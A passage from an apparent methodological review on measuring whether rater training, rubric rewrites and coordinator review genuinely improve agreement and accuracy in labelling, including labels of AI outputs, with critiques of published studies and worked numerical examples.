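The fourth trial compared long and short frame-of-reference training. Surgeons matched expert scores 88% of the time after the longer course and 80% after the shorter one, a difference that was not significant. An improvement of 8 points would matter to most developers, but only ten of the 44 surgeons were in the smaller group. If surgeons' accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points, a trial of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether the longer course was better, and because it had no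 untrained group, it can't show whether either course helped.

Of the ten studies in which physicians rated other skills, such as examining a patient, four found a benefit. Only one of the four found that agreement improved, after a four-day workshop that combined instruction in the rubric with frame-of-reference training. Vergis and colleagues considered this the only high-quality study in their review. Another found that a one-hour session made physicians more accurate at using a checklist. The other two found that the quality of written assessments improved.

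The review therefore gives developers little reason to expect a short video to help, but it doesn't show that training is useless. Many of the studies were small, and only two included a calculation of how many raters they needed.

### When a training exam selects the raters

Crowdsourcing platforms can supply far more raters. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, ran 34 conditions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 40 workers in each and 50 items per worker. Workers estimated how many people were in a picture, judged the tone of a tweet, picked the odd word out of a list, or judged whether a tweet was credible.

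On the first three tasks, the researchers compared workers who faced no entry requirement with four other groups: workers selected for their record on the platform, workers who had passed a reading test, workers who had trained on the task, and workers who had done both the test and the training. Each condition ran with and without a bonus for matching the majority. Screening and training both improved results. On the harder tasks, accuracy was about 55 to 80% in the control conditions and 65 to 90% with screening or training.

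However, the "training only" workers also had to pass an exam by labelling at least 8 of 10 items correctly. An exam can produce a gain of this size even if nobody learns anything. Suppose half the applicants are right 90% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, so average accuracy is 75%. About 93% of the stronger group pass, but only 17% of the weaker group do. Average accuracy among those who pass is about 85%.

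The experiment is good evidence for training and selection combined. That may be all a developer with plenty of applicants needs to know, but one with a fixed team needs to know the effect of training alone. Researchers could measure this by giving every applicant the same exam, randomly assigning those who pass to training or no training, and testing both groups on new items.

Mitra and colleagues also conclude that screening and training work better than changes to the process, such as having workers judge one another's answers or paying them for answers that are more common than people predict. Their second experiment, which compared these methods on the credibility task, can't support that conclusion because every condition included screening and training. The most successful condition paid workers to match the majority, which was also how the experiment measured success. When the researchers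 instead compared answers with those of three librarians, they found no significant differences between conditions.

### Gains without a control group

Uncontrolled studies often report larger improvements. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* (Frey-Vogel, Dzara and colleagues, 2024) reports that reliability rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after six paediatricians attended a three-hour frame-of-reference workshop on assessing how well junior doctors teach. The paper calls this inter-rater reliability, but its results table shows that the figures measure agreement with an expert standard. The scale's designers set that standard, and one of them ran the training.

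The raters' agreement with the experts was also very low to start with. Before the workshop, they chose the same answer as the experts, out of three for each teaching behaviour, 26% of the time, which is less often than random guessing would. After the workshop, they did so 62% of the time. Raters who start that low may improve a great deal just by reading a guidebook, and Frey-Vogel and colleagues suggest testing the guidebook without the workshop. The raters may also have been tested on videos they had seen in the workshop, since the paper describes only three training videos.

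When trained raters later assessed 48 recordings of real teaching, the reliability of the scores was 0.50. The junior doctors' overall ability accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in scores, and high reliability is hard to achieve when the people being rated differ so little, so the result doesn't mean that the training had worn off. The paper attributes 2.1% of the variation to raters, but the rater-related entries in its table add up to 11.6%.

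More training can also bring scores closer together without helping raters tell cases apart. In two Swiss studies, called RELY 1 and RELY 2, psychiatrists estimated how much work people claiming disability benefits could still do, from 0 to 100%. Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues (2019), in *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, gave the second group twice as many hours of training, with a manual and exercises to align their ratings. These are the results for jobs other than the patient's last one:

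| | RELY 1 | RELY 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings within 25 points | 61.6% | 73.6% |
| Variance between patients | 457 | 292 |
| Variance between psychiatrists | 88 | 50 |
| Remaining variance | 515 | 328 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Ratings of the same patient were closer together in RELY 2, but so were ratings of different patients. All three variances fell by 36% to 43%, so the intraclass correlation hardly changed. The same thing would happen if raters of AI outputs began giving nearly every response a 3 or a 4. Their scores would differ by fewer points, but the developer would be no better at telling good responses from bad ones.

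Kunz and colleagues had planned a randomised trial, but administrative changes prevented it. The two studies had different patients, apart from 15 whose recorded interviews the researchers reused, and most of the psychiatrists in RELY 2 were new. The patients in RELY 2 may have been more alike, in which case the training may have reduced rating error while the similarity of the patients kept the intraclass correlation down. In both studies, the psychiatrists rated their certainty above 7 out of 10 on average, although they often disagreed about the same patient.

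*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026) found almost no change in agreement after practice. The study's 25 annotators read AI-written dialogues and identified techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, attended a calibration session, labelled about 175 more dialogues over two weeks, and then labelled the first 30 again. Overall, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant. Alpha rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the psychologists and communication experts, and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the adolescents, parents and teachers.

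The annotators' average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, and they also felt more competent. They had changed many of their answers, keeping on average only 65% of the labels for each technique. They may have learned something that agreement doesn't measure. Markiewicz and colleagues point out that AI models did slightly better when they learned from the later labels; with 30 examples, one model's score rose from 0.521 to 0.536. But the models were scored against labels that the same annotators had produced after the calibration session, so the improvement could mean that the later labels were more accurate or just that they followed the habits the annotators had settled into.

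### Re-rating items that raters have discussed

Testing raters on the items they discussed in a calibration session can make the session look more effective than it was. Suppose two raters judge 40 items and disagree on 12, so they agree on 70%. They meet, settle all 12, and rate the same 40 items again a week later. If they remember what they decided on nine of the 12 and nothing else changes, they will agree on 37 items, or 92.5%, but they may still agree on only 70% of new items.

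The 95% agreement among researchers on OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project has the same weakness. They reached it on comparisons they had discussed, whereas their agreement was about 65% on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. The discussions may well have taught them something they could apply to other summaries, but the 95% isn't evidence of this because it includes the decisions they reached together.

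Researchers who describe a calibration exercise should therefore state whether raters saw new items afterwards. In the main text, Badawi and colleagues describe a shared set of ten conversation turns for the workshop with trainee clinicians, but in the appendix they write that the rounds before and after the workshop used different sets. Memory of particular items could explain all of the reviewers' improvement if they coded the same turns twice, but none of it if the appendix is right.

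Markiewicz and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the repeated dialogues out of their calibration session, although annotators could still have remembered their own first answers. To check whether raters remember the group's decisions, researchers can include a few discussed items in the final test, but should report those results separately. If agreement rises on the discussed items but not on new ones, raters settled some cases in the session without learning a rule they could apply to others.

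### A sound test of a session

A fair test randomly assigns raters to the session or to an active control, such as practicing alone on the same examples. Both groups then judge items they haven't seen before.

The unseen items should include cases where a newly taught rule applies and similar cases where it doesn't. If a session teaches raters to fail medical answers that give a dangerous dose, the test should also include answers with unusual but correct doses. Raters who have learned to fail every unusual dose will agree with one another on these items but be wrong.

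If groups attend separate sessions, the researcher should check agreement between groups as well as within them. Suppose 40 raters attend four sessions of ten. Raters from the same session agree on 84% of unseen items, raters from different sessions on 76%, and control raters on 75%. Each group has mostly learned its own standard, so counting only pairs from the same session would suggest a gain of 9 points. Average agreement among all trained raters is about 78%, a gain of only 3 points, because 600 of the 780 possible pairs come from different sessions.

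The researcher should test raters soon after the session and at least twice more over the following months, with new items each time. Little is known about how quickly training effects fade. Vergis and colleagues report that the benefit of the four-day workshop for physicians lasted eight months. In RELY 1, an average of 404 days passed between training and rating, compared with 41 days in RELY 2. Kunz and colleagues suspect that the RELY 1 raters had forgotten much of what they learned, but the RELY 2 raters also had more training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the delay mattered.

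Decay can greatly change the value of a session. If the gain starts at G₀ points and halves every h weeks, the average gain over T weeks is

G₀ × h/(T ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

If a session initially adds 6 points and that gain halves every 8 weeks, the average gain over 24 weeks is about 2.5 points. Repeating the session every 8 weeks would raise the average to about 4.3 points if each repeat restored the full 6-point gain, but the developer would pay for three sessions instead of one. Ongoing supervision might also slow the decay.

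The difference between the arms can shrink because the control raters improve, even if the trained raters have forgotten nothing. Suppose the trained raters' accuracy is 84% both one week and twelve weeks after the session, while the control arm improves from 78% to 82%. The effect falls from 6 points to 2. This could realistically happen, since unassisted raters in the Google DeepMind study also improved between rounds. In this case the session helped raters learn sooner, which is more useful to a six-week project than to a permanent team. Reporting each arm's accuracy separately shows whether the trained raters got worse or the controls got better, provided the items in each test are equally difficult.

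Each test should measure accuracy as well as agreement, using reference labels that are independent of the trainer, which they were not in the Cochrane trial. It should also record raters' confidence. If training makes raters more certain but not more accurate, they may ask for help less often, and a developer who gives confident labels more weight will also give more weight to the raters' mistakes.

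## Testing a rubric change

A new rubric can change the right verdict on an item, whereas a calibration session usually teaches raters to apply an existing rubric and leaves the right verdict unchanged. Suppose a developer replaces "Is this medical answer helpful?" with "Does this medical answer tell the user to see a doctor?" Agreement will probably rise, because the second question is easier. But raters will not have become better at judging helpfulness, and the developer will no longer know which answers are helpful.

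### What a rewrite can change

Some rewrites only make the wording clearer. One criterion in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, is met only if the response doesn't ask the user for more information. When Han and Kim tried this criterion on a response made up only of questions, two AI judges marked it as met, even though one of them had correctly explained that the response asked questions and should fail. Asking judges directly whether the response requests more information might prevent this mistake without changing which responses are acceptable.

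Other rewrites change the standard, so some items that used to fail now pass. The two annotators of tau2-bench conversations did this when they decided to forgive missteps the agent had corrected. A rewrite can also change the scale, for example from three labels to two, or split one question into several. The new BeaverTails rubric split safety into 14 harm categories and settled some disputed cases at the same time.

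A developer who edits a rubric may change the standard without meaning to. To check, the people responsible for the rubric can label about 50 items under both versions before any rater sees the new one. If a rewrite meant to clarify the rubric changes their verdict on ten items, they should look at those ten and decide whether they misread the old wording or wrote a new rule.

### An experiment with three sets of instructions

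Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by giving three groups of 20 annotators the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

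Because the researchers assigned annotators at random and used the same posts, easier items can't explain the difference. The mix of labels can't explain it either. The published figures imply that the rarer label made up about 17% of ratings in the group with detailed guidelines and about 20% in the other two. This slightly more uneven mix would, if anything, lower kappa.

The third group answered the same question as the second and had a definition to go with it, yet its annotators agreed no more than people who gave personal opinions. Asking people to apply criteria instead of their own feelings was therefore not enough to increase agreement. The two groups with short instructions also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that annotators who get little guidance fall back on their own views.

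Röttger and colleagues describe the third group as a control for the length and complexity of the guidelines, but it can't fully serve that purpose because its own instructions were short. A long document may make people work more slowly and carefully regardless of its content. Length alone is unlikely to add 20 points, but measuring its effect would require a group with equally long guidelines on less relevant matters. The experiment also can't show which of the detailed rules mattered.

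The experiment also does not show that the second group was more accurate. The first group was asked about personal feeling, so none of its answers could be wrong. The second group applied one definition of hate speech, and the two groups may have called different posts hateful. Röttger and colleagues published the annotated data, so other researchers could check this by comparing raters across groups. The experiment is from 2021 and used social media posts rather than AI outputs, but it is still strong evidence that detailed rules can make people agree when a short definition does not.

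### Merging categories

Merging two labels can raise raw agreement without changing any rater's judgement. Suppose two raters choose at random among three equally likely labels. They agree on 3 × (1/3)² = 33% of items. If the developer merges two of the labels, raw agreement rises to (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56%, but kappa remains zero.

Merging labels can never lower raw agreement, because every pair of ratings that matched before still matches. With raters who aren't guessing, it can also raise kappa, and the size of the rise depends on which labels the developer merges. Suppose two raters mark 100 responses as satisfying a criterion, partly satisfying it or not satisfying it. They agree on 30, 20 and 20 responses respectively. They split between "satisfied" and "partly" on 20 responses and between "partly" and "not" on the other 10. If these splits go each way equally often, the results are:

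| Labels | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 70% | 0.54 |
| "Partly" counted as "not satisfied" | 80% | 0.58 |
| "Partly" counted as "satisfied" | 90% | 0.73 |

To find out whether a two-label scale changes how people judge, the researcher should convert the three-label arm's ratings to the same two labels before comparing the arms. Suppose raters with three labels agree on 70% of items, which becomes 80% after merging, and raters given only two labels agree on 83%. The simpler scale then improved agreement by 3 points, and the other 10 points of the 13-point difference come from merging the labels.

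*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that using two labels instead of three raised agreement between AI judges and experts by about 20 points, measured by macro F1. The paper's benchmark tests "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports, against 2,593 criteria written by experts. Nine experts and three AI judges decided whether reports satisfied each criterion. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the AI judge's uses of the label that match the experts' and R is the share of the experts' uses that the AI judge matches.

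Macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three labels and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. But they produced the two-label results by counting "partially satisfied" verdicts as "not satisfied". The same merger would raise the macro F1 of an AI judge guessing at random among three equally common labels from 0.33 to 0.50, so the reported gain could occur without any improvement in judging. The gain is also not evidence about agreement among human raters, because macro F1 here measures how well models match people.

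Whether to keep a middle label depends on what the developer needs from the scores. In this benchmark, the three agents ranked in the same order under both scales, so merging labels would have been fine for a developer who only wanted the ranking. However, merging removes information about whether a report nearly met a criterion.

### Splitting one judgement into several

A single question may force raters to weigh two goals against each other. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organised answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal that warns of the legal risks is less harmful. They followed the BeaverTails method and had raters rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They argue that this avoids confusing raters and keeps the conflict between the two goals from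 biasing their answers.

Suppose helpfulness and safety conflict in 30% of pairs. On those pairs, raters who must give one overall ranking agree half the time, because some put helpfulness first and others put safety first. On the rest they agree 80% of the time. Overall agreement is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. If they instead rank helpfulness and safety separately and agree on 80% of pairs for each, agreement rises by 9 points. Someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Dai and colleagues handled this during training, by rewarding predicted helpfulness while limiting predicted harm. Deciding during training may be better, since it applies one policy to every response, but the rise in agreement comes partly from no longer asking raters to decide.

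Agreement can be low even when raters answer separate questions, as it was for both rankings in BeaverTails. To learn whether splitting the ranking helped, a researcher would have to randomly assign some raters to give a single ranking and others to give separate ones, with both groups judging the same pairs of responses.

The comparison also needs a common measure. If raters agree on 95% of answers to each of five sub-questions, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all five for only 0.95⁵ = 77% of items, so it would be misleading to compare the 95% with agreement on the old overall question. Raw agreement on a rare harm category is also misleading, because raters who rarely tick the category will mostly agree even if they tick it at random. The researcher should therefore choose a rule in advance for combining the sub-question answers into an overall verdict, then compare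 agreement on that verdict with agreement under the old rubric.

The rule for combining separate scores matters. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared people's overall scores for student essays with other people's scores for separate qualities such as organisation and word choice. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the essays in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. To combine the separate scores, it ranked one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. Tau was between 0.59 and 0.68 for the three essay topics. Some of the difference between the two sets of scores came from the rubrics themselves, because one counted writing conventions and the other told raters to ignore them.

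Splitting the question didn't reliably help AI judges match people either. On a test of how well responses followed instructions, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.536 with human scores. Tau was 0.464 when it answered yes/no sub-questions one at a time and 0.167 when it answered them all together.

### Rewording and adding examples

Huynh and colleagues also added context and three scored examples to the rubrics for essay qualities. For word choice on one essay topic, tau between model and human scores rose from 0.452 to 0.554 with GPT-4o but fell from 0.547 to 0.507 with Llama 3.1. Both models are now old. More importantly, only the models were given the edited rubrics, while the human scores came from existing datasets. The study therefore shows how an edit changes a model's ability to reproduce those scores, but not whether human raters would agree more after reading the examples.

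Longer criteria can be worse than short ones. Sharma and colleagues found that adding brief examples to their criteria raised macro F1 between an AI judge and experts by 1 to 4 points. Having an AI model expand the criteria with qualifiers and further examples lowered macro F1 by 15 to 22 points. The researchers suspect that the expansion shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis. If so, the AI judge may have applied the expanded criteria correctly but disagreed with experts who had the original ones in mind.

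Even a paraphrase might affect human raters, but one published figure for this effect seems to have no source. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) reports that paraphrased guidelines reduced kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although annotators confirmed that the task was the same. It credits the finding to a 2014 article about labelling names in German text, which it cites under the wrong title. *NoSta-D Named Entity Annotation for German* (Benikova, Biemann and Reznicek, 2014), which describes that project, mentions no test of paraphrases and gives neither figure. Researchers shouldn't rely on the claimed drop until someone finds the original experiment.

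Subasic and colleagues also had ten freelancers rate 650 items using the original instructions and four paraphrases of them. Fleiss' kappa was 0.80 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so neither can be compared with an ordinary kappa or alpha. These figures describe agreement when raters use a mixture of wordings. Measuring the effect of rewording also requires raters who all read the same version.

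Benikova and colleagues did report a comparison that is more useful for testing a rubric. Four annotators met to discuss the guidelines, which the researchers clarified and expanded with examples. The average kappa between pairs of these annotators was 0.63. Three new annotators then worked from the revised document alone, and their average kappa was 0.74. They also labelled 180 sentences an hour, compared with 120 for the first team.

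The second team may have been better, and the first team worked while the rules were still changing, so the difference of 0.11 isn't an estimate of the revision's effect. But the second team's result shows that newcomers could reach a kappa of 0.74 from the document alone. Raters who have attended months of meetings may agree because they remember rulings that nobody wrote down. A developer who plans to hire more raters should test a new rubric on newcomers who have only read it.

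### Editing the clauses that judges dispute

Developers often look for the parts of a rubric that cause the most disagreement and rewrite them. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested this approach with a good control, although their judges were all AI models (five from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

The researchers first had an editor model split the rubrics of three benchmarks into 75 clauses. The judges applied each clause to a fifth of the data, which the researchers kept out of the final test. For each quality being scored, the editor then rewrote the clauses on which pairs of judges most often disagreed, up to five clauses or half the total, whichever was smaller. The researchers gave it the disputed items and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. The editor also added pairs of examples to a clause if all five judges had agreed that one item passed and another failed.

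Rewriting 23 clauses might raise agreement simply because the new text is clearer or has more examples. To test this, Han and Kim made another version of each rubric in which the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses, chosen at random from those it had left unchanged. This matched-edit control shows whether the choice of clauses matters.

The table gives the difference in each comparison on the remaining data. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. The measure of agreement with people is Kendall's tau for the news summaries, macro F1 for the medical conversations and a rank correlation for the dialogues.

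| Dataset | Judges' agreement, compared with original rubric | Judges' agreement, compared with random edits | Agreement with people, compared with original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Dialogues (USR) | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Han and Kim set a standard in advance that a gain in agreement had to be at least 0.05, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Only the two gains among judges of news summaries met it. The interval for the gain over the original rubric was 0.046 to 0.092. Random edits hardly changed the judges' agreement, so the choice of clauses mattered.

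However, the judges did not come detectably closer to the experts. The interval for the change in tau was −0.037 to 0.021, which is consistent with a small improvement or a somewhat larger decline. On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after the targeted edits than after the random ones, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, but the interval for each difference included zero.

Han and Kim suggest a reason. When a clause has two possible readings, an editor who knows only that the judges disagree can't know which reading the human experts had. The editor may pick the wrong one, and the judges will then agree on it. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This advice is sensible for human raters too, since a coordinator who rewrites a rubric to end an argument could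 also pick the wrong reading.

The lack of an effect on the other two datasets has at least two possible explanations. The edits to HealthBench affected only 5 of 34 criteria and about 15% of the test items, so even a large improvement on those items would have raised overall agreement only a little. Agreement was already high on several qualities in the dialogue dataset.

The experiment can't show how people would respond to the same edits. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the editor may have favoured wording that those judges read alike. Human raters also have habits from earlier work and may not read every clause each time. But the matched-edit control would work just as well with human raters, and it is the most useful part of the study for anyone designing a test with them.

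### A sound comparison of two rubrics

The researcher should randomly assign raters to the old or new rubric and have both groups rate the same anchor set over the same period. Each group needs an equal chance to get used to its rubric. Raters who have used the old rubric for a year may do worse in their first week with a new one, even if it is better. Suppose their agreement falls from 80% to 76% in the first week, then reaches 84% in the fourth. A researcher who stopped after one week would reject a good rubric. The old-rubric group should also reread its instructions and practise on the same number of items as the new-rubric group, because a refresher may help them too. If the developer mainly wants to know which rubric suits future hires, it is fairer to test both rubrics on new raters.

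A third arm can be a matched-edit control. Its raters get the old rubric with as many clauses rewritten and examples added as in the new one, but in places that rarely cause disputes. If both revised rubrics raise agreement by 5 points, the gain probably comes from fresh wording, added examples or closer reading. A developer who only has to choose between the old and new rubrics can leave out this arm and move its raters to the other two.

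Accuracy needs a separate set of reference labels for each rubric if the standard has changed. One panel of experts can label the anchor set under the old rubric and another under the new one, without seeing each other's answers. Each arm should then be compared with its own reference. Suppose the two references give the same verdict on 80 items and different verdicts on 20:

| Arm | Accuracy on the 80 unchanged items | Accuracy on the 20 changed items | Overall accuracy |
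|---|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| New rubric | 85% | 90% | 86% |

The whole gain of 6 points comes from the 20 items on which the right verdict changed. The new standard is easier to apply to those items, but raters are no better at judging the rest. If the developer meant only to clarify the wording, the new rubric went further and changed the standard. If the developer meant to change the standard, the table shows that raters can apply the new one, but not that it is better. To show that, the developer needs evidence from outside both rubrics, such as whether users can act safely on the medical answers that each rubric passes.

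### When the same raters can use both rubrics

In a crossover design, every rater uses both rubrics. A randomly chosen half start with the old one, and the rest start with the new one. This works best for changes to layout, scale or the order of questions. It works badly when the new rubric contains rules that raters will remember, because they may keep applying those rules after they switch to the old rubric.

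Random order makes it possible to remove the effect of practice. Let O₁ and O₂ be accuracy with the old rubric in the first and second periods, and N₁ and N₂ accuracy with the new one. The estimated effect is

[(N₂ − O₁) + (N₁ − O₂)] / 2

Suppose the new rubric adds 4 points to agreement and practice adds 3. Raters who use the old rubric first go from 70% to 77%, so the new rubric appears to add 7 points. Raters who use the new rubric first go from 74% to 73%, so it appears to add only 1 point. The average of the two is 4 points, the new rubric's true effect.

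However, if the second group keeps using some of the new rules, it may score 76% with the old rubric instead of 73%. The estimate then falls to (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5 points. Comparing the groups in the first period alone still gives the correct 4 points (74% − 70%), because nobody had yet changed rubrics. When carryover is likely, the researcher should plan from the start to use a separate group for each rubric.

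When carryover is unlikely, a crossover needs far fewer raters because each rater's general skill cancels out. With the planning figures used earlier, two separate groups of 20 raters who judge 100 items each can detect a difference of about 8 points in accuracy. The same 40 raters in a crossover, judging 100 items with each rubric, could detect about 2.5 points if the rubric change affected every rater and item equally. The crossover requires twice as much rating, but doubling the number of items in the separate groups would help much less.

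Each rater should judge different items in the two periods, and each half of the anchor set should appear equally often under each rubric and in each period. The researcher should measure agreement only among raters who used the same rubric on the same items in the same period.

A researcher may want raters to judge the same item under both rubrics to see how often their verdicts change. Raters change some verdicts even when the rubric stays the same, as they did in *Consistency is Key*, so the study also needs groups that use the old rubric twice or the new rubric twice, with the same interval between ratings. If 30% of verdicts change when raters switch rubrics and 25% change when they don't, the new rubric accounts for only about 5 of those 30 percentage points.

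## Testing coordinators and reviewers

A coordinator can raise agreement by teaching raters, by changing the rubric one ruling at a time, or by correcting labels after the raters have finished. Correcting labels changes the data but not the raters' judgement. A brief search found no trial comparing teams of raters with and without a coordinator. The closest evidence comes from studies of grammar annotation, exam marking and crowdsourced writing, each of which covers only part of a coordinator's job.

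### What coordinators do

| What the coordinator does | Can it improve raters' judgement? | Does it make judgements dependent? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | Yes, for the rater who asked | Yes, among raters who get the same answer |
| Relays a ruling to everyone | Yes, if raters apply it to new items | Yes, because all raters follow one decision |
| Gives a rater individual feedback | Yes | Yes, because it draws raters towards the coordinator's view |
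| Corrects labels before delivery | Only if raters see the corrections | Final labels share the reviewer's mistakes |
| Settles a dispute | Only if raters learn the outcome | Final labels share the coordinator's mistakes |
| Removes a rater | No | No |

Relying on a coordinator can improve raters' labels if the coordinator is accurate enough. Suppose three raters working independently are each right 60% of the time on a question, so their majority vote is right about 65% of the time. If they all follow a coordinator who is right 90% of the time, the majority vote is also right 90% of the time. If the coordinator is right only 60% of the time, the raters still agree perfectly, but the accuracy of their majority vote falls to 60%. Agreement can also fall when the coordinator answers one rater privately, because that rater then applies a rule the others haven't heard.

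### First labels and final labels

In the earlier example, three raters are each right on 80% of pass/fail items and make independent errors. The developer can have three reviewers each check a different rater's labels and independently correct half of the mistakes, or have a single reviewer, who is right on 85% of items, check all three raters' labels and replace any that look wrong.

| Labels | Agreement between pairs | Majority verdict right |
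|---|---|---|
| First labels | 68% | 89.6% |
| Final labels, three separate reviewers | 82% | 97.2% |
| Final labels, one reviewer for all three | 100% | 85% |

The first labels are the same in every row. Separate review greatly improves the data. The single reviewer replaces three opinions with one and makes the majority verdict worse than it was without review, even though agreement on the final labels is highest with the single reviewer.

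A researcher can separate these effects only if the rating software keeps a history. It should store:

- the rater's first label, saved before the rater sees anyone else's label or comment
- every later change, who made it, and whether that person had seen the first label
- the final label
- each question from a rater, with the answer and the time it took
- the wording and date of every ruling, and which raters received it
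- every removal of a rater, with the date and reason

The dates matter because a ruling can change the right verdict. If a ruling on 10 March reverses the verdict on a tenth of items, a rater who judged those items on 9 March will disagree with one who judged them on 11 March, even though both followed the rules in force at the time. The researcher should compare each label with the reference verdict that applied when the label was made, and calculate agreement only between ratings that were both made before the ruling or both made after it.

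Some papers report agreement on raters' first labels. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of a language model's answers, two people rated answers on a five-level rubric without knowing which arm each answer came from. Their agreement before adjudication was 68%. The paper reports this figure because a later one would reflect their discussion and not the reliability of the rubric. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* reports agreement for both passes, and on one rating task alpha was 0.819 on the first pass and 0.892 on the second.

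### How a visible label influences the reviewer

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reviewers are biased towards the annotation they are checking. Five students with months of experience marked the grammatical structure of 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned one student to annotate it from scratch and another to review that annotation. Two more reviewed the output of two automatic parsers, Turbo and RBG. The reviewers didn't know where the annotations had come from, and the form required them to mark their approval so that they wouldn't skip words.

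The table shows how often each parser's output matched the reviewed annotations on both a word's grammatical link and the label of that link.

| Starting point for the reviewer | Match with Turbo | Match with RBG |
|---|---|---|
| A student's annotation | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well against annotations that a person had started, but each scored higher against annotations that reviewers had started from its own output. The fifth student ranked the disputed choices without knowing their source and preferred the version started by a person 57 to 64% of the time. Anchoring had therefore made the final annotations somewhat worse.

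In a second experiment, two students annotated each of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of the two versions. Review raised agreement between the versions from 88.3% to 90.3%. Since the reviewers worked separately, the rise more likely came from corrected mistakes than from a shared opinion.

These students checked grammar, and the parsers are now old. Exam marking is closer to rating because a second person checks the first person's score. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, cite two studies from the 1970s in which second markers agreed less with the first when they could not see the first mark. Their own data, from A-level exams in England in 2003, fit this pattern. On papers with holistic rubrics, the median gap between markers' scores and those of supervisors,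 who could see the marker's score, was 2.0 percentage points. The median gap between markers' scores and those the principal examiner had set in advance was 2.7 points. The two comparisons used different scripts, and markers chose the ones their supervisors checked, so seeing the marker's score may not explain the whole difference.

A developer can measure anchoring directly by hiding the first label on a random tenth of reviewed items. Suppose reviewers disagree with 20% of the hidden labels but change only 8% of the visible ones. Seeing the label would then have suppressed more than half of their disagreements. Reference labels would show whether those disagreements would have made the labels more accurate.

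### Expert feedback, peer feedback and self-assessment

Individual feedback might improve the work people do before anyone reviews it. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* with crowdworkers who each wrote six product reviews. They assigned workers in rotation to expert feedback, self-assessment against a checklist, or neither. The expert scored every original review from 1 to 9 without knowing the writer's group. After feedback began, the average scores were 6.01 with expert feedback, 6.35 with self-assessment and 5.69 with neither. Both gains were statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of feedback was not.

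These scores are equivalent to first labels because they exclude the edits workers made after feedback. Dow and colleagues scored those edits separately. For the reviews that workers revised, another assessor gave the originals an average of 5.58 and the revised versions an average of 5.87.

Selection could explain much of the difference between groups. The analysis included 49 of the 67 workers who had no feedback, 36 of the 73 with expert feedback, and 20 of the 67 who assessed themselves. Dow and colleagues excluded 25 people in the two feedback groups for quitting early, but nobody in the no-feedback group for that reason. They acknowledge that assessment may have driven poor performers away. Changes over time are better evidence of learning. Scores rose by 0.25 points per review with self-assessment and by 0.10 with expert feedback, though the latter trend was borderline significant.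 Scores did not rise without feedback. When other crowdworkers judged the reviews, the reviews' scores did not differ significantly between groups.

Paying experts to give feedback is expensive, so developers may promote experienced raters to do it. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a text. One group only wrote questions, and another also had to explain them. The other two groups had a tutorial and three practice rounds with feedback, and only the better writers advanced after each round. Experts graded the practice questions in one of these groups, while in the other they graded the first round and promoted workers graded the rest.

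The researchers wanted questions that people could answer but AI models could not. The table shows how many points higher people scored than two models, both now old, on questions where all the human answerers agreed.

| Group | Lead over RoBERTa | Lead over UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Questions with explanations | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Feedback mainly from promoted workers | 9.7 | 1.4 |
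| Feedback from experts | 13.9 | 6.7 |

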